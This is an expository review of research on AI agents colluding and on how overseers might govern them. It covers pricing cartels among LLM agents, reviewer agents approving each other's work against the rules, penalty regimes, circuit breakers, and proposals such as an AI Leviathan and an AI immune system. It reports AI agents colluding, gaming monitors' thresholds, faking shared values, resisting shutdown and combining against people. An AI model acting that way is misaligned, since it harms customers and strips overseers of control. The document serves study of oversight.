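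Fixed fines also fail to change the price that a cartel eventually settles on, according to a model by the economist Joseph Harrington that Garra (2026) describes in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. If the fine is too small to stop the growers from colluding, they owe the same whether they charge 45 or 55, so they charge 55. Damages that grow with the harm do lower the price. If the growers expect to pay back a fifth of everything customers pay above the competitive price of 40, their most profitable price falls to 51.25. If they expect to pay back half, it falls to 40 and the cartel gains nothing.

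Garra tested damages on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that set prices in a simulated market. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents whose instructions stressed protecting profits averaged 0.57. A written warning that someone was monitoring the market brought this down to 0.24, and damages brought it down to 0.08. Nobody told the agents about the damages, so they must have responded to their lower profits. These figures are rough because each condition had only seven runs.

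Small fines do much less. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a language model as a warden that fined two others in a similar pricing game. An index of collusive profit was 0.44 without the warden and 0.39 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The fines came to a few percent of profits, but the agents had been earning about 23% more than they would have by competing. Even if the warden had caught every offence, fines that small could not have made competing more profitable than colluding.

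### A market with a public rulebook

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the most detailed test of penalties for colluding language models. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain the idea behind it in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They argue that training cannot guarantee that agents will keep to their principles under pressure, so overseers should also shape the agents' surroundings to make compliance the best choice.

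In the experiment, language models ran two firms and decided each round how much of each of two products to make. The models could not message each other, but they saw the market's recent history and kept notes. Earlier research had found that models in such a market tend to divide it between them, with each firm making almost only the product it can make more cheaply.

The rulebook takes the form of a governance graph, which is a map of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended, with routes back from each. The system publishes the graph before the first round as a file that software can read, and nobody can change it during the run. Two programs apply it:

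- **The Oracle** turns market results into cases. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model. It looks for firms that change their output together, outputs that stay almost the same as each other for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
- **The Controller** applies penalties. It checks that the rulebook allows the move a case calls for, carries it out, and records the evidence and the penalty in a log that accepts additions but no changes.

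A firm that keeps to one product gets a warning first, with no fine. If it continues, it is fined 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm cannot produce for several rounds. A firm that competes again for two rounds can earn a credit that reduces its fine. Every round, each firm sees its own and its rival's standing, along with advice on how to recover.

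Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this Institutional regime with an Ungoverned market and with a Constitutional regime, in which the agents' instructions included an unenforced written ban on collusion. They tested all six possible pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model paired with itself. They ran each pairing 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. They graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe), according to how far the firms' specialisation and market shares exceeded competitive levels.

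| Regime | Mean tier | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion | Firms' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | 3.1 | 71% | 50% | $79,829 |
| Constitutional | 3.0 | 69% | 44% | $76,711 |
| Institutional | 1.8 | 24% | 5.6% | $66,815 |

The Institutional regime reduced collusion in all six configurations. The written ban had no reliable effect. With the ban, the mean tier fell from 3.2 to 2.4 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 for GPT-5 Mini.

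The threat of penalties was not enough by itself. Over the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. Only nine runs had no warning or penalty, so the Controller must have acted in at least 34 of the 43 runs that ended in tier 1. These counts don't show whether it stopped collusion early in those runs or the Oracle flagged firms that were competing fairly.

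The result also depends on what the researchers measured. The Oracle looks for specialisation and dominance, the tiers measure the same two things, and firms received notices to diversify. Two firms could meet all these criteria and still collude, by each making both products while limiting total output to keep prices high. Profits did fall, but partly because of the fines. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that enforced rules change the behaviour they target, but weaker evidence that they stop collusion in general. It also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of telling firms their standing every round.

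Real markets are harder to govern than the one Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied, which had two firms with two products. They note that it had no contracts, no private information and no firms entering or leaving. They also warn that agents could learn to stay just under fixed thresholds, which is easier when the rules are public.

Whoever writes the rulebook decides what counts as fair competition. Here the researchers wrote it, after trying several versions in the same kind of market. In the vegetable market, a limit on specialisation could penalise a small farm that grows only lettuce, and an operator with its own farms might gladly keep that limit. The public log would let the farm prove that the Controller had broken the rules, but would not help if the rules were unfair.

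### Replacing the agents or removing the cause

Besides penalizing agents, an overseer can replace them, erase their memory or change their task. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested these responses on pairs of agents that were already colluding. The agents checked computer code, then approved or rejected each other's checks. The rules allowed an agent to approve only if it had seen its partner's complete log, but the messages were too short to hold one. Approving usually earned 10 points anyway, so many pairs began to approve each other's work without the logs.

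Cahyono saved 15 pairs of each of three models at that point and restarted them under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents broke the rule:

| Response | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop the reward and announce it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Deduct 10 points without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
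| Deduct 10 points and name the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Replace one agent, keep the reward | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Erase both memories, keep the reward | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Erase both memories, stop the reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The deduction only cancelled the usual reward for approving, so the agents had little to lose by continuing. A larger deduction might have worked better. It is more surprising that so many pairs kept approving after the reward had stopped. The agents' records of their own past approvals seem to have kept them doing so, and deleting only part of those records, such as the chat, usually did not stop them.

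Replacing one agent worked poorly while the reward continued. The new agent always followed the rule at first, but it soon learned that approving brought a reward, and its partner was already willing to collude. Even when the new agent was a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

The most reliable response was to fix the task. Once Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, the colluding agents approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. An overseer that finds agents cheating should therefore check whether they have an honest way to do the job. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks that no model had ever solved. A price cartel can't be fixed as easily, because the agents collude to earn the profit that their firms want.

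### What carries over from human cartels

Regulators have long fought human cartels. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the regulators' methods into five kinds and look for an AI version of each. The work is conceptual, so most of the proposals still need testing.

**Sanctions** deter collusion by making the penalty larger than the gain. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. An overseer can lower an agent's reward, take away its tools or exclude it from valuable deals. But a developer could alter 1% of a banned model's parameters and present the result as a new agent, and there is no accepted standard for when a changed model counts as a different one. Suspending one copy also does little if a thousand others behave the same way.

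**Leniency** rewards the first member to report a cartel. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing its cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest immunity for the first agent to defect and hand over its logs, and bounties for agents that report others. They also describe a scheme by Banerjee (2023) that guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays out only if the others retaliate. In theory, sellers then rush to cut prices and the scheme never has to pay.

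An AI agent may make a poor informant, though. It could file false reports against rivals, or take turns with its partners at colluding and confessing. An agent that has only learned to match prices may not represent this as an agreement, so it would have nothing to confess. Overseers also can't count on agents to come forward unprompted. METR found no agent that alerted a human to the attack on Hugging Face.

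**Auditing** AI agents is easier than auditing people in one respect, because an auditor can replay an episode without the agents' messages and see whether the agents still coordinate. But agents built on the same model may act alike without coordinating. Agents may also learn which patterns an auditor looks for, so Idowu and colleagues recommend doing some audits at random.

**Market design** makes collusion harder to sustain. Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut its partners before they can react, and delayed price reports make cheating harder for the cartel to spot. New competitors can help too. After a fourth mobile operator entered the French market in 2012, the other three launched the low-cost brands they had been holding back. In Garra's experiment, adding a third seller that picked prices at random around the old competitive level lowered the other two sellers' prices more than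 damages did.

However, hiding information also hinders honest coordination, and agents can still signal through the timing of their actions. Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing different models, but the evidence is inconsistent. They cite a study in which diversity reduced collusion, whereas mixed pairs in the governance-graph experiment colluded about as much as identical ones.

**Governance** covers the people and procedures around the agents. The team that profits from an agent's performance should not set the threshold for flagging it, and overseers should rotate so that they don't grow too close to those they oversee. Idowu and colleagues also want a shutdown switch that humans operate. But human procedures work for thousands of decisions a day rather than millions, and agents can change their strategy within hours. It is also often unclear whether the developer, the company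 that adapted the model or the platform is responsible for the result.

### Circuit breakers and shared limits

When a failure spreads quickly, an overseer may have to act before it knows who is responsible. A circuit breaker automatically slows or halts a group of agents when their activity crosses a threshold, much as stock exchanges suspend trading during a crash. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a tiered version for markets of AI agents. A sudden jump in transactions might trigger higher fees or a limit on how often the fastest agents can act. In the most serious cases, the breaker would pause all non-essential activity until someone had worked out what was wrong.

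Permanent limits can prevent some failures. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's framework for managing agents caps how many can run at once and how far they can pass work down a chain. Such a cap does little harm when the extra activity is useless, as it was when Anthropic's agents sent 2.4 million requests to a system that accepted 117, but it can delay urgent work that a larger team could finish sooner.

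Limits on each agent can also fail to protect the group. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 simple purchasing agents working for one company. Each could spend up to $50,000 per order and had a limit on how often it could buy. The company could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. When a price alert led all the agents to buy at once, every order was within the rules, but the losses averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate. With 1,000 agents, they reached 48 times the tolerable amount.

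A circuit breaker that stopped all buying once losses hit the company's limit worked well only with instant information. When the information arrived 50 time steps late, which was as long as the rush lasted, losses reached 2.2 times the limit. By then the agents had placed orders that nobody could undo.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared budget instead. Before each order goes through, the system deducts a cautious estimate of the loss the company could not recover, and refuses any order that would overdraw the budget. This kept losses within the limit in all 300 runs. The agents could not get around it by splitting a large order into small ones, because the deduction depends on the amount at risk.

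The company lost business because the budget let through only 14% of the orders in the rush. Once the budget was spent, ordinary orders also had to wait for it to reset. When one team of agents went rogue, an innocent team that shared its budget could complete only 48% of its work. Giving each team its own smaller budget raised this to 89%. Letting people approve a limited number of extra orders restored most of the trade after a rush but added $75,000 to the company's losses.

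The budget also depends on accurate estimates. In one test, the event that set off the rush also made losses harder to recover, and the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs while its accounts showed nothing wrong.

In the vegetable market, a shared limit on extra orders could stop the buyers' agents from emptying the stalls by noon after news of a poor harvest. The operator would still have to choose whose orders to refuse. If it served whoever ordered first, the hotel chain could get ahead of the hospital by running a faster agent. The operator could reserve a share for the hospital, but then it would be deciding which buyers matter most.

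## How would a system for coordinating advanced AIs work?

The operator of the vegetable market can ration orders because every buyer's agent has to trade through it. Agents that deal with each other across companies and countries have no such operator. Several researchers have therefore proposed a coordinating system, a standing arrangement above individual AIs that sets rules for them, monitors them and enforces the rules. Some call it a meta-system.

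Such a system needs four functions. In the vegetable market they would look like this:

- **Setting rules:** somebody decides that no buyer may order more than a week's stock.
- **Watching:** a monitor notices that the hotel chain's agent has ordered two weeks' stock through a second account.
- **Settling disputes:** somebody hears the hotel chain's claim that the second account belongs to another firm.
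- **Enforcing:** the operator cancels the order or suspends the agent.

The system needs enforcement to do more than write reports. It also needs a way to settle disputes, or it would punish every agent that a monitor wrongly flagged. The proposals differ mainly in who performs each function and how much humans do.

### The argument for coordination

Rivals can push each other into risks that none of them wants. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines military leaders who believe that handing weapons over to AIs carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that refusing while the enemy goes ahead means certain defeat. Both sides accept the risk. If the two sides' risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one loses control, and neither has gained an advantage. Both would be better off refraining, but neither can safely do so unless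 it can check that the other is refraining too.

AIs may also come into conflict, as Anthropic's coding agents did over a shared piece of software. Giving each AI a sensible goal does not prevent conflict. Hendrycks points out that in 2010 one part of the US government urged Americans to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, human oversight in real time will often be impossible, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, by the ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, says an error can spread through 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people notice it after ten minutes and can act only after thirty. The group, part of a Japanese AI safety network, cites no measurements to support these figures.

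The attack on Hugging Face was much slower, and OpenAI failed to stop it because staff did not understand the warnings. That is a good reason to have AI help people understand warnings, but a weaker reason to let AI act on them alone. The simulated buying rush is a better argument for automatic enforcement, because the company could not reverse the losses by the time it saw them.

### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

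Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread themselves with little regard for people. Some developers may build considerate AIs, but others will build less considerate ones that outcompete them. With no authority over them, the AIs could end up in something like Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where nobody is safe from anyone else.

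Humans have partly escaped this condition. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that humans form a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which weaker individuals band together to stop anyone who tries to dominate them. Weapons help because a slight person with a pistol can defeat a much stronger one. Hendrycks compares such a group to Hobbes's Leviathan, a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence. Unlike a Leviathan, which is permanent, a group that unites against a bully can disband afterward.

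In an AI Leviathan, many AIs with different goals would delegate some of their power to a collective in return for protection and order. Humans could belong to it too. If one AI tried to seize control, the members would combine to stop it. Hendrycks thinks that laws and incentives may help prevent malicious AIs from emerging, but that a Leviathan is the best defence against one that already exists.

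This works only if no AI is stronger than all the others combined. To see how quickly the task gets harder, suppose that power can simply be added up and that a defector holds a share s of it. If a fraction j of the remaining power unites against the defector, the coalition is stronger when

j > s / (1 − s).

A defector with 10% of all power loses if agents holding just over 11% of the remaining power unite against it. A defector with 30% loses only if 43% of the remaining power unites, and one with 45% only if 82% does. At 50%, even a coalition of everyone else is no stronger than the defector. Hendrycks worries about this because power is often very unevenly distributed. He notes that eight billionaires own as much as the poorer half of humanity. If advanced AIs turn out to have few vulnerabilities, there may also be no equivalent of the pistol, which lets a weak person kill a strong one.

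He wants people to start building the technical infrastructure for AIs to cooperate openly before they need it. The internet began as an academic tool with little thought for security, and decades of repairs have not fully secured it. He does not specify what the infrastructure would consist of, who would write the Leviathan's rules or who would settle disputes between its members.

AIs that can unite against a defector could use the same ability against people. Hendrycks therefore argues that the Leviathan must not become fully independent of humans, which is difficult because humans have little to offer advanced AIs. He finds some hope in coral reefs, where corals give algae shelter and compounds they need, and the algae pass on up to 90% of the organic material they make. Humans would be in the coral's position, giving little and receiving a lot. However, the study Hendrycks cites for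 the 90% figure is about how this partnership breaks down in warm water, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

People could try to make themselves necessary by designing AIs that function properly only if humans are doing well. Hendrycks doubts that this would last. AIs could do many things more efficiently without humans, so an AI that lost this requirement would have an advantage. If one AI in a thousand lacked the requirement and such AIs multiplied 2% faster each generation, they would be in the majority after about 350 generations, or about two weeks if a generation takes an hour.

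This calculation assumes that nobody removes the faster-growing AIs. A Leviathan could remove them, but only if its own members still had a reason to keep humans necessary. Hendrycks sees the dependence as useful mainly in the short term, until relations between humans and AIs stabilize. He has since added that the relationship must be transparent as well as mutually beneficial, or humans risk losing control.

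### An economy inside a sandbox

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Nenad Tomašev and four colleagues at Google DeepMind, starts from a different danger. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a group of agents that each lack general ability. Most safety research assumes AGI will arrive as a single system whose developer can test it.

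In the paper's example, one agent takes on a financial report, a second finds the news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends. Together they can produce the report, which none of them could do alone. Businesses have a reason to build such groups because a cheap specialist is often good enough and the most capable model costs too much for most tasks. The transition could be sudden if somebody introduced a better way to assign work, and people might not recognise that it had happened. The group might also hire humans for narrow tasks while setting the goals itself.

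Single agents have become much more capable since the paper appeared. According to the paper, the longest software tasks that most models could complete were under three hours long. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. General ability may therefore arrive in one system after all. Tomašev and colleagues argue that their safeguards would still be useful in that case, because such systems would interact with each other.

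Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside a sandbox economy, which *Virtual Agent Economies* defines as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents do business with one another. The sandbox's permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa. A sealed sandbox would be safest but almost useless, because simulated goods, such as vegetables, are no use to people. They therefore prefer a partly permeable sandbox in which the operator defines, monitors and controls every channel to the outside.

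The design has four layers of defence: the market's rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation. To enter the market, a grower's agent would register a permanent cryptographic identity that names the farm's legal owner. Any agents it created would also be linked to that owner. The grower's agent would have to show that it resists manipulation and that authorised people can shut it down. It would also register as a seller, and that role would determine what data and tools it could use.

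An agent would deposit a bond before taking on work with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to whoever the agent had harmed or to an insurance pool. AI judges would also decide whether agents had fulfilled their contracts. Several independent bodies of trained human overseers would sit above these AI systems, with the power to investigate and intervene.

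Other rules would change agents' incentives. A tiny charge on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding a service. At a hundredth of a cent per request, Anthropic's agents would have owed $240 for their 2.4 million job requests. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay more than one that added something new, because the repetition makes the database worse for everyone else.

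To catch a patchwork AGI, monitors would look for sudden jumps in what groups of agents can do, and for subgroups whose members work together unusually closely. The system could then quarantine those agents or limit their computing power. Detection may be the hardest part to build, since Riedl's tests for coordination revealed almost nothing about any single group.

Tomašev and colleagues want the exact triggers for intervention to change over time and stay secret, so that agents cannot stay just below them. This avoids one weakness of the public governance graph, but the secrecy would make it harder for a small farm to prove that the operator had treated it unfairly.

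Careful agents may also lose business because safety checks take time and money. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that lets an agent charge more, but this works only if customers value the certificate. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a later design for economies of AI agents, still lists this problem among its gaps.

The case for using several layers depends on the layers failing independently. But the design uses AI models as judges, overseers and monitors, and AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the measures are not fully developed yet.

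### Yamakawa's AI immune system

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, plans for a future in which people cannot control the most capable AIs. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* starts from this premise but says that such AIs may be more than a century away, that humanity may decide not to build them, or that somebody may find a way to control them.

Yamakawa (2018), in *Fundamental consideration on future society with speed tolerances*, argues that technology changes society faster than people can adapt its rules, so they will have to let AI decide some of those rules, within limits. Yamakawa and Matsuo, in *Life revolution scenario*, go much further and propose handing control of technology to a society of digital life.

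*The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), which Yamakawa launched, lists the use of the most advanced AIs as an "immune system" among its strategies. The plan in the ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* is for AIs to watch one another all the time and to stop dangerous behaviour within 15 to 30 seconds. It has four layers:

1. Sensors monitor agents' activity logs and use of resources.
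2. Local guardians combine the sensors' signals and can isolate a program or restrict its resources at once.
3. Regional hubs vote on threats that need wider judgement, and should reach a decision in one to three seconds.
4. A global network collects threat patterns from everywhere and updates the policies.

Responses would escalate from dialogue to restriction, then isolation, and finally human judgement. Software would automatically flag breaches of international agreements. The system would also trace the history of each AI's code, which could help identify a banned model that a developer has slightly altered and presented as new.

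The voting method is supposed to work even when some voters are compromised, and methods of this kind usually tolerate just under a third. That is a lot if attackers have to compromise each hub separately, but if many hubs run the same model, one weakness could affect them all. The ALIGN group also argues that the difficulty of fooling every monitor grows exponentially with the number of monitors. This is true only if the monitors fail independently, and Kohli's nine AI judges were only about as useful as two independent ones.

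The attack on Hugging Face showed that the system also cannot assume AIs will report each other. However, the agents involved did not have the job of monitoring, and OpenAI's separate reviewing model did much better when it read the records.

People would make the decisions until 2027. From then until 2032, the system would handle known threats by itself and bring in people for new kinds of cases. By 2035, it would run almost entirely without people and would also watch for catastrophic actions by humans. The first empirical test is much more modest, a competition to detect collusion in conversations between AI agents that assess insurance cases.

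The rules are the most contentious part of the proposal. The ALIGN group believes that AIs learn to get around standards that humans impose, so it wants standards to emerge from interaction among AIs, with some human influence. It argues that all AIs, whatever their other goals, have an interest in continuing to exist and in a stable society, so they would have less reason to evade rules that serve those interests. It also expects less conflict among digital beings, because copying information takes almost no resources.

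A stable rule among AIs can still be bad for everyone else. When Anthropic's simulated sellers matched each other's prices to the penny, they had settled on a stable standard that would have cost their customers money. Even if information is easy to copy, computing power and access to systems remain scarce, and Anthropic's agents fought over both. The ALIGN group accepts that humans might not find the resulting standards acceptable, and promises only to make it more likely that they will.

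*The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes a meeting in July 2025 at which one speaker asked how to judge what counts as deviant when AIs hold diverse beliefs. Yamakawa answered that disputes over facts should fade as evidence builds up. Disputes over values, in Yamakawa's view, need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist, but this answer leaves open who writes those rules.

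In an essay on societies of digital life, Yamakawa describes another way to settle disputes, called a distributed goal management system. Each AI derives its own goals from one common goal, shares them, helps mediate conflicts and checks that the others' goals are acceptable. If the vegetable market had the common goal of feeding the city with the least waste, the agents could decide whether the hospital or the hotel should get the last crates. But the hotel chain's agent works for the hotel chain, so Yamakawa's scheme suits AIs built around a common goal better than AIs that work for competing firms.

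The three proposals divide the work as follows:

| | AI Leviathan | Sandbox economy | AI immune system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting rules** | Not specified | Market designers, standards bodies and governments | People at first, later mostly interaction among AIs |
| **Watching** | Member AIs, by cooperating openly | Automated monitors and human overseers | AIs watching each other |
| **Settling disputes** | Not specified | AI judges, human overseers and the law | Votes among regional hubs, with people as the last step |
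| **Enforcing** | The members' combined power | Loss of bonds, blocked identities and trading halts | Automatic restriction and isolation |
| **Humans' part** | Members whom the AIs must continue to need | Owners, overseers and regulators | Decision-makers until 2027, with almost no routine role by 2035 |

### Why would a strong AI join and stay?

An AI considering joining the AI Leviathan for protection has to weigh that protection against the fees and lost freedom that come with membership. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 in a conflict if it stays outside and a 2% chance if it joins. Joining reduces its expected loss by 80, so it should join if the fees and lost freedom amount to 50. If a stronger AI has only a 3% chance of losing 1,000 outside, even perfect protection is worth only 30 to it, so it should stay out on the same terms. The AI Leviathan would therefore appeal least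 to the strongest AIs, even though it most needs their power.

The sandbox economy offers access to customers, which could attract strong agents as well as weak ones. For now, the company that owns an agent decides whether it joins, so the incentives only have to appeal to companies. That would change if AIs began to decide for themselves.

*Against Coercion* (2026) treats AIs that can choose as parties to a social contract. It predicts that if people impose values by force, advanced systems will pretend to hold those values while looking for ways to remove them. An AI that came to share values such as honesty and freedom from coercion might keep them willingly. But the contract would forbid developers to interrupt or overwrite such an AI without its consent, while Tomašev and colleagues require that others can reliably shut down every agent. An AI that only appeared to share human values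 would gain a great deal from such a contract, because nobody could correct it afterwards.

Members also need a reason to keep following the rules. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) suggests a correlated equilibrium, an idea from the game theorist Robert Aumann. A neutral source, such as a traffic light, sends each player a signal, and no player can do better by ignoring it as long as the others follow theirs.

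Suppose two AIs want the same block of computing time. Each can take it or wait, with these payoffs:

| | AI 2 takes it | AI 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 takes it** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **AI 1 waits** | 2, 7 | 1, 1 |

If both AIs follow the same strategy without a signal, the stable outcome is for each to take the block three-quarters of the time. They then clash in 56% of cases and earn 1.75 each on average. If a fair coin decides whose turn it is, they never clash and earn 4.50 each on average. Neither has a reason to ignore the coin, because the AI whose turn it is gets 7 by taking the block and 1 by waiting, while the other gets 2 by waiting and 0 by taking it.

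Suppose AI 1 has become strong enough to get 3 from a clash. When the coin tells it to wait, it does better by taking the block anyway. The system could add a bonus of more than 1 for waiting or a penalty of more than 1 for clashing. A bonus rewards AI 1 for being dangerous, and a penalty works only if the others can still impose it. The paper leaves open whether a society of humans and AGIs would have any stable equilibrium.

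### What happens to those outside

Each proposal treats outsiders differently. Members of an AI Leviathan would act together against any outsider that threatened them. The sandbox economy would refuse entry to agents without a registered identity. The immune system would isolate or shut down anything it classified as dangerous.

Refusing an agent entry protects the market but does not stop the agent from operating elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements so that misaligned agents have no safe haven. At the 2025 dialogue, the panel also discussed how to monitor AI systems built abroad that nobody can inspect, and stressed the importance of domestic data centres. The safety researcher Yusuke Hayashi suggested that where nobody can shut down a group of AIs, others might change its beliefs through targeted messages, much as election campaigns do with voters. Relying on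 this method would require AIs that are open to manipulation, which attackers could also exploit.

Some outsiders will have done nothing wrong. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), which describes a design in which agents carry their own defences, warns that only agents with enough resources may be able to run them. In the vegetable market, a small farm might stay outside because it cannot pay for certification. The paper also says that it is unclear who is responsible when an automatic defence blocks harmless activity, and that heavy defence may make attacks evolve faster, as antibiotics do with bacteria.

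### Would ordinary law and markets be enough?

Many AI agents have an owner, and existing law governs what owners do. Tomašev and colleagues point out that corporate law holds a firm liable as a single entity, without first working out which employee caused the harm. The law could treat a group of agents similarly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that society could also assign an AI a specific set of obligations where that would resolve a conflict between people.

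Insurance can then give owners a reason to be careful. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, and a safety measure would reduce this to 0.02%. The measure saves $8,000 a year in expected damage, so an owner who must pay for all the damage should be willing to spend up to that much on it. An owner with only $1 million to lose would save just $800 a year. Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive, because the insurer covers the full loss and can charge less for safer agents. But the insurer must be able to estimate the risk, which is difficult for new kinds of agents.

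Regulation can also prevent harm. Hendrycks gives the example of US aviation, where a regulator approves new aircraft before they enter service and deaths on commercial flights fell by 95% in 20 years. He adds that aviation's rules came from fatal accidents, and that AI regulation can't wait for accidents to happen. Countries without a common government can make treaties, as they have for nuclear weapons.

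These tools would probably be enough to deal with a cartel in the vegetable market, because the growers are known, a court can order them to repay the overcharge, and the market will still exist after the trial. The tools are weaker against harm that nobody can compensate, and against agents whose owners are unknown or beyond any court's reach. Eric Drexler's alternative, which keeps advanced AI divided into services with limited tasks, is meant to avoid some of these cases.

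The case for an AI Leviathan or an immune system depends most on whether people will still be able to enforce the law against the strongest AIs. As long as those AIs run in data centres that a government can order to shut down, the government can enforce the law itself, using AI monitors to help it see what is happening. If AIs could resist or escape such an order, only other AIs might be strong enough to restrain them. People would have to build and test a system of these restraining AIs beforehand, while they could still correct it.

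## Could a coordinating system concentrate power?

A system strong enough to stop the most powerful AI may also be strong enough to stop everyone else. Concentration of power means a state in which one actor, or a few acting together, can override everyone else and nobody can remove them. The objection to coordinating systems has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To restrain a defector, the system needs more power than any member has.
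2. To find defectors, it has to watch every member, so it learns things about them that nobody else knows.
3. Whoever directs that power and holds that knowledge can use both against anyone who tries to remove them.
4. The system therefore creates the kind of power that people built it to prevent.

The first two premises mostly describe the system's job, although an AI Leviathan would have power only while enough members agreed to act together. The third premise is more doubtful. A city's police force is stronger than any resident and keeps records that residents cannot see, yet a mayor can usually dismiss its chief. The officers depend on the city for their wages, and most would refuse to fight for a chief who had lost the job.

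*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about AI in general. Concentrated power does not by itself lead to catastrophe, and anyone who argues that it will has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the means of correction fail. For a coordinating system, there are four possible explanations: one member may outgrow the rest, the member AIs may combine against people, the people in charge may misuse the system, or it may work as intended but become impossible to change.

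### One member outgrows the rest

Hendrycks accepts that a Leviathan is useless if one agent is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose ten AIs form a Leviathan, ranked from strongest to weakest, and the power of the AI ranked r is proportional to 1/rⁿ. If n is 0, all ten are equally strong. If n is 1, the second AI has half as much power as the first, and the third has a third as much. The last column shows the share of the other nine AIs' combined power needed to match the strongest.

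| n | Strongest AI's share | Second AI's share | Share of the others' power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 14% | 25% |
| 1 | 34% | 17% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 18% | Just over 100%, so impossible |
| 2 | 65% | 16% | Impossible |

When n is 1, the strongest AI holds 34% of all power, and the second, third and fourth can together outweigh it with 37%. But if the second sides with the strongest, those two hold 51% and the other eight cannot stop them. A Leviathan can therefore fail well before any single member has a majority.

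Counting agents can also hide how concentrated power is. If six of ten equally strong agents run on the same model, a flaw in that model could turn 60% of the group's power against the rest. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through developer interfaces in 2025, so at least one of them had 29% or more. A Leviathan made of many agents from three developers may be closer to one with three members, although usage is only a rough guide to power and copies of a model do not always act alike, as AISI's test showed.

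The balance can also change quickly. If the strongest member starts with 20% of all power and doubles its power every four months, while the others take six months to double theirs, it will have half of all power after two years. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's estimate of how much a lead could grow once AI does all the work of AI research. He gives a 40% chance that better software alone would then produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. In that case, a rival four months behind would face a far more capable opponent.

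*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes an industry prediction that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". It also reports that companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

Two trends could help lagging developers keep up. Davidson and colleagues point out that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of three each year when they wrote, and that the number of groups training models close to the leading ones had grown since 2020. They think these trends are weaker than the forces favouring concentration. The small number of leading developers is well documented, but the claim that one of them will get far enough ahead to defeat a coalition is a forecast.

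Even if the forecast is right, dominance by one member is mainly a reason to expect the Leviathan to fail. It would not show that the Leviathan caused the dominance, since the same AI would face even less resistance if nobody had organised against it. The Leviathan could make matters worse, however, if it relied on its strongest member for most of the enforcement, because that member would gain the others' confidential records and a recognised right to act against them.

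### The member AIs combine against people

Hendrycks says it would be catastrophic if a Leviathan's members colluded against humans. He describes a Leviathan as trading the risk from a single agent for risks from the whole system, and thinks this is plausibly worthwhile because a group of AIs with differing goals may be less dangerous than one powerful AI.

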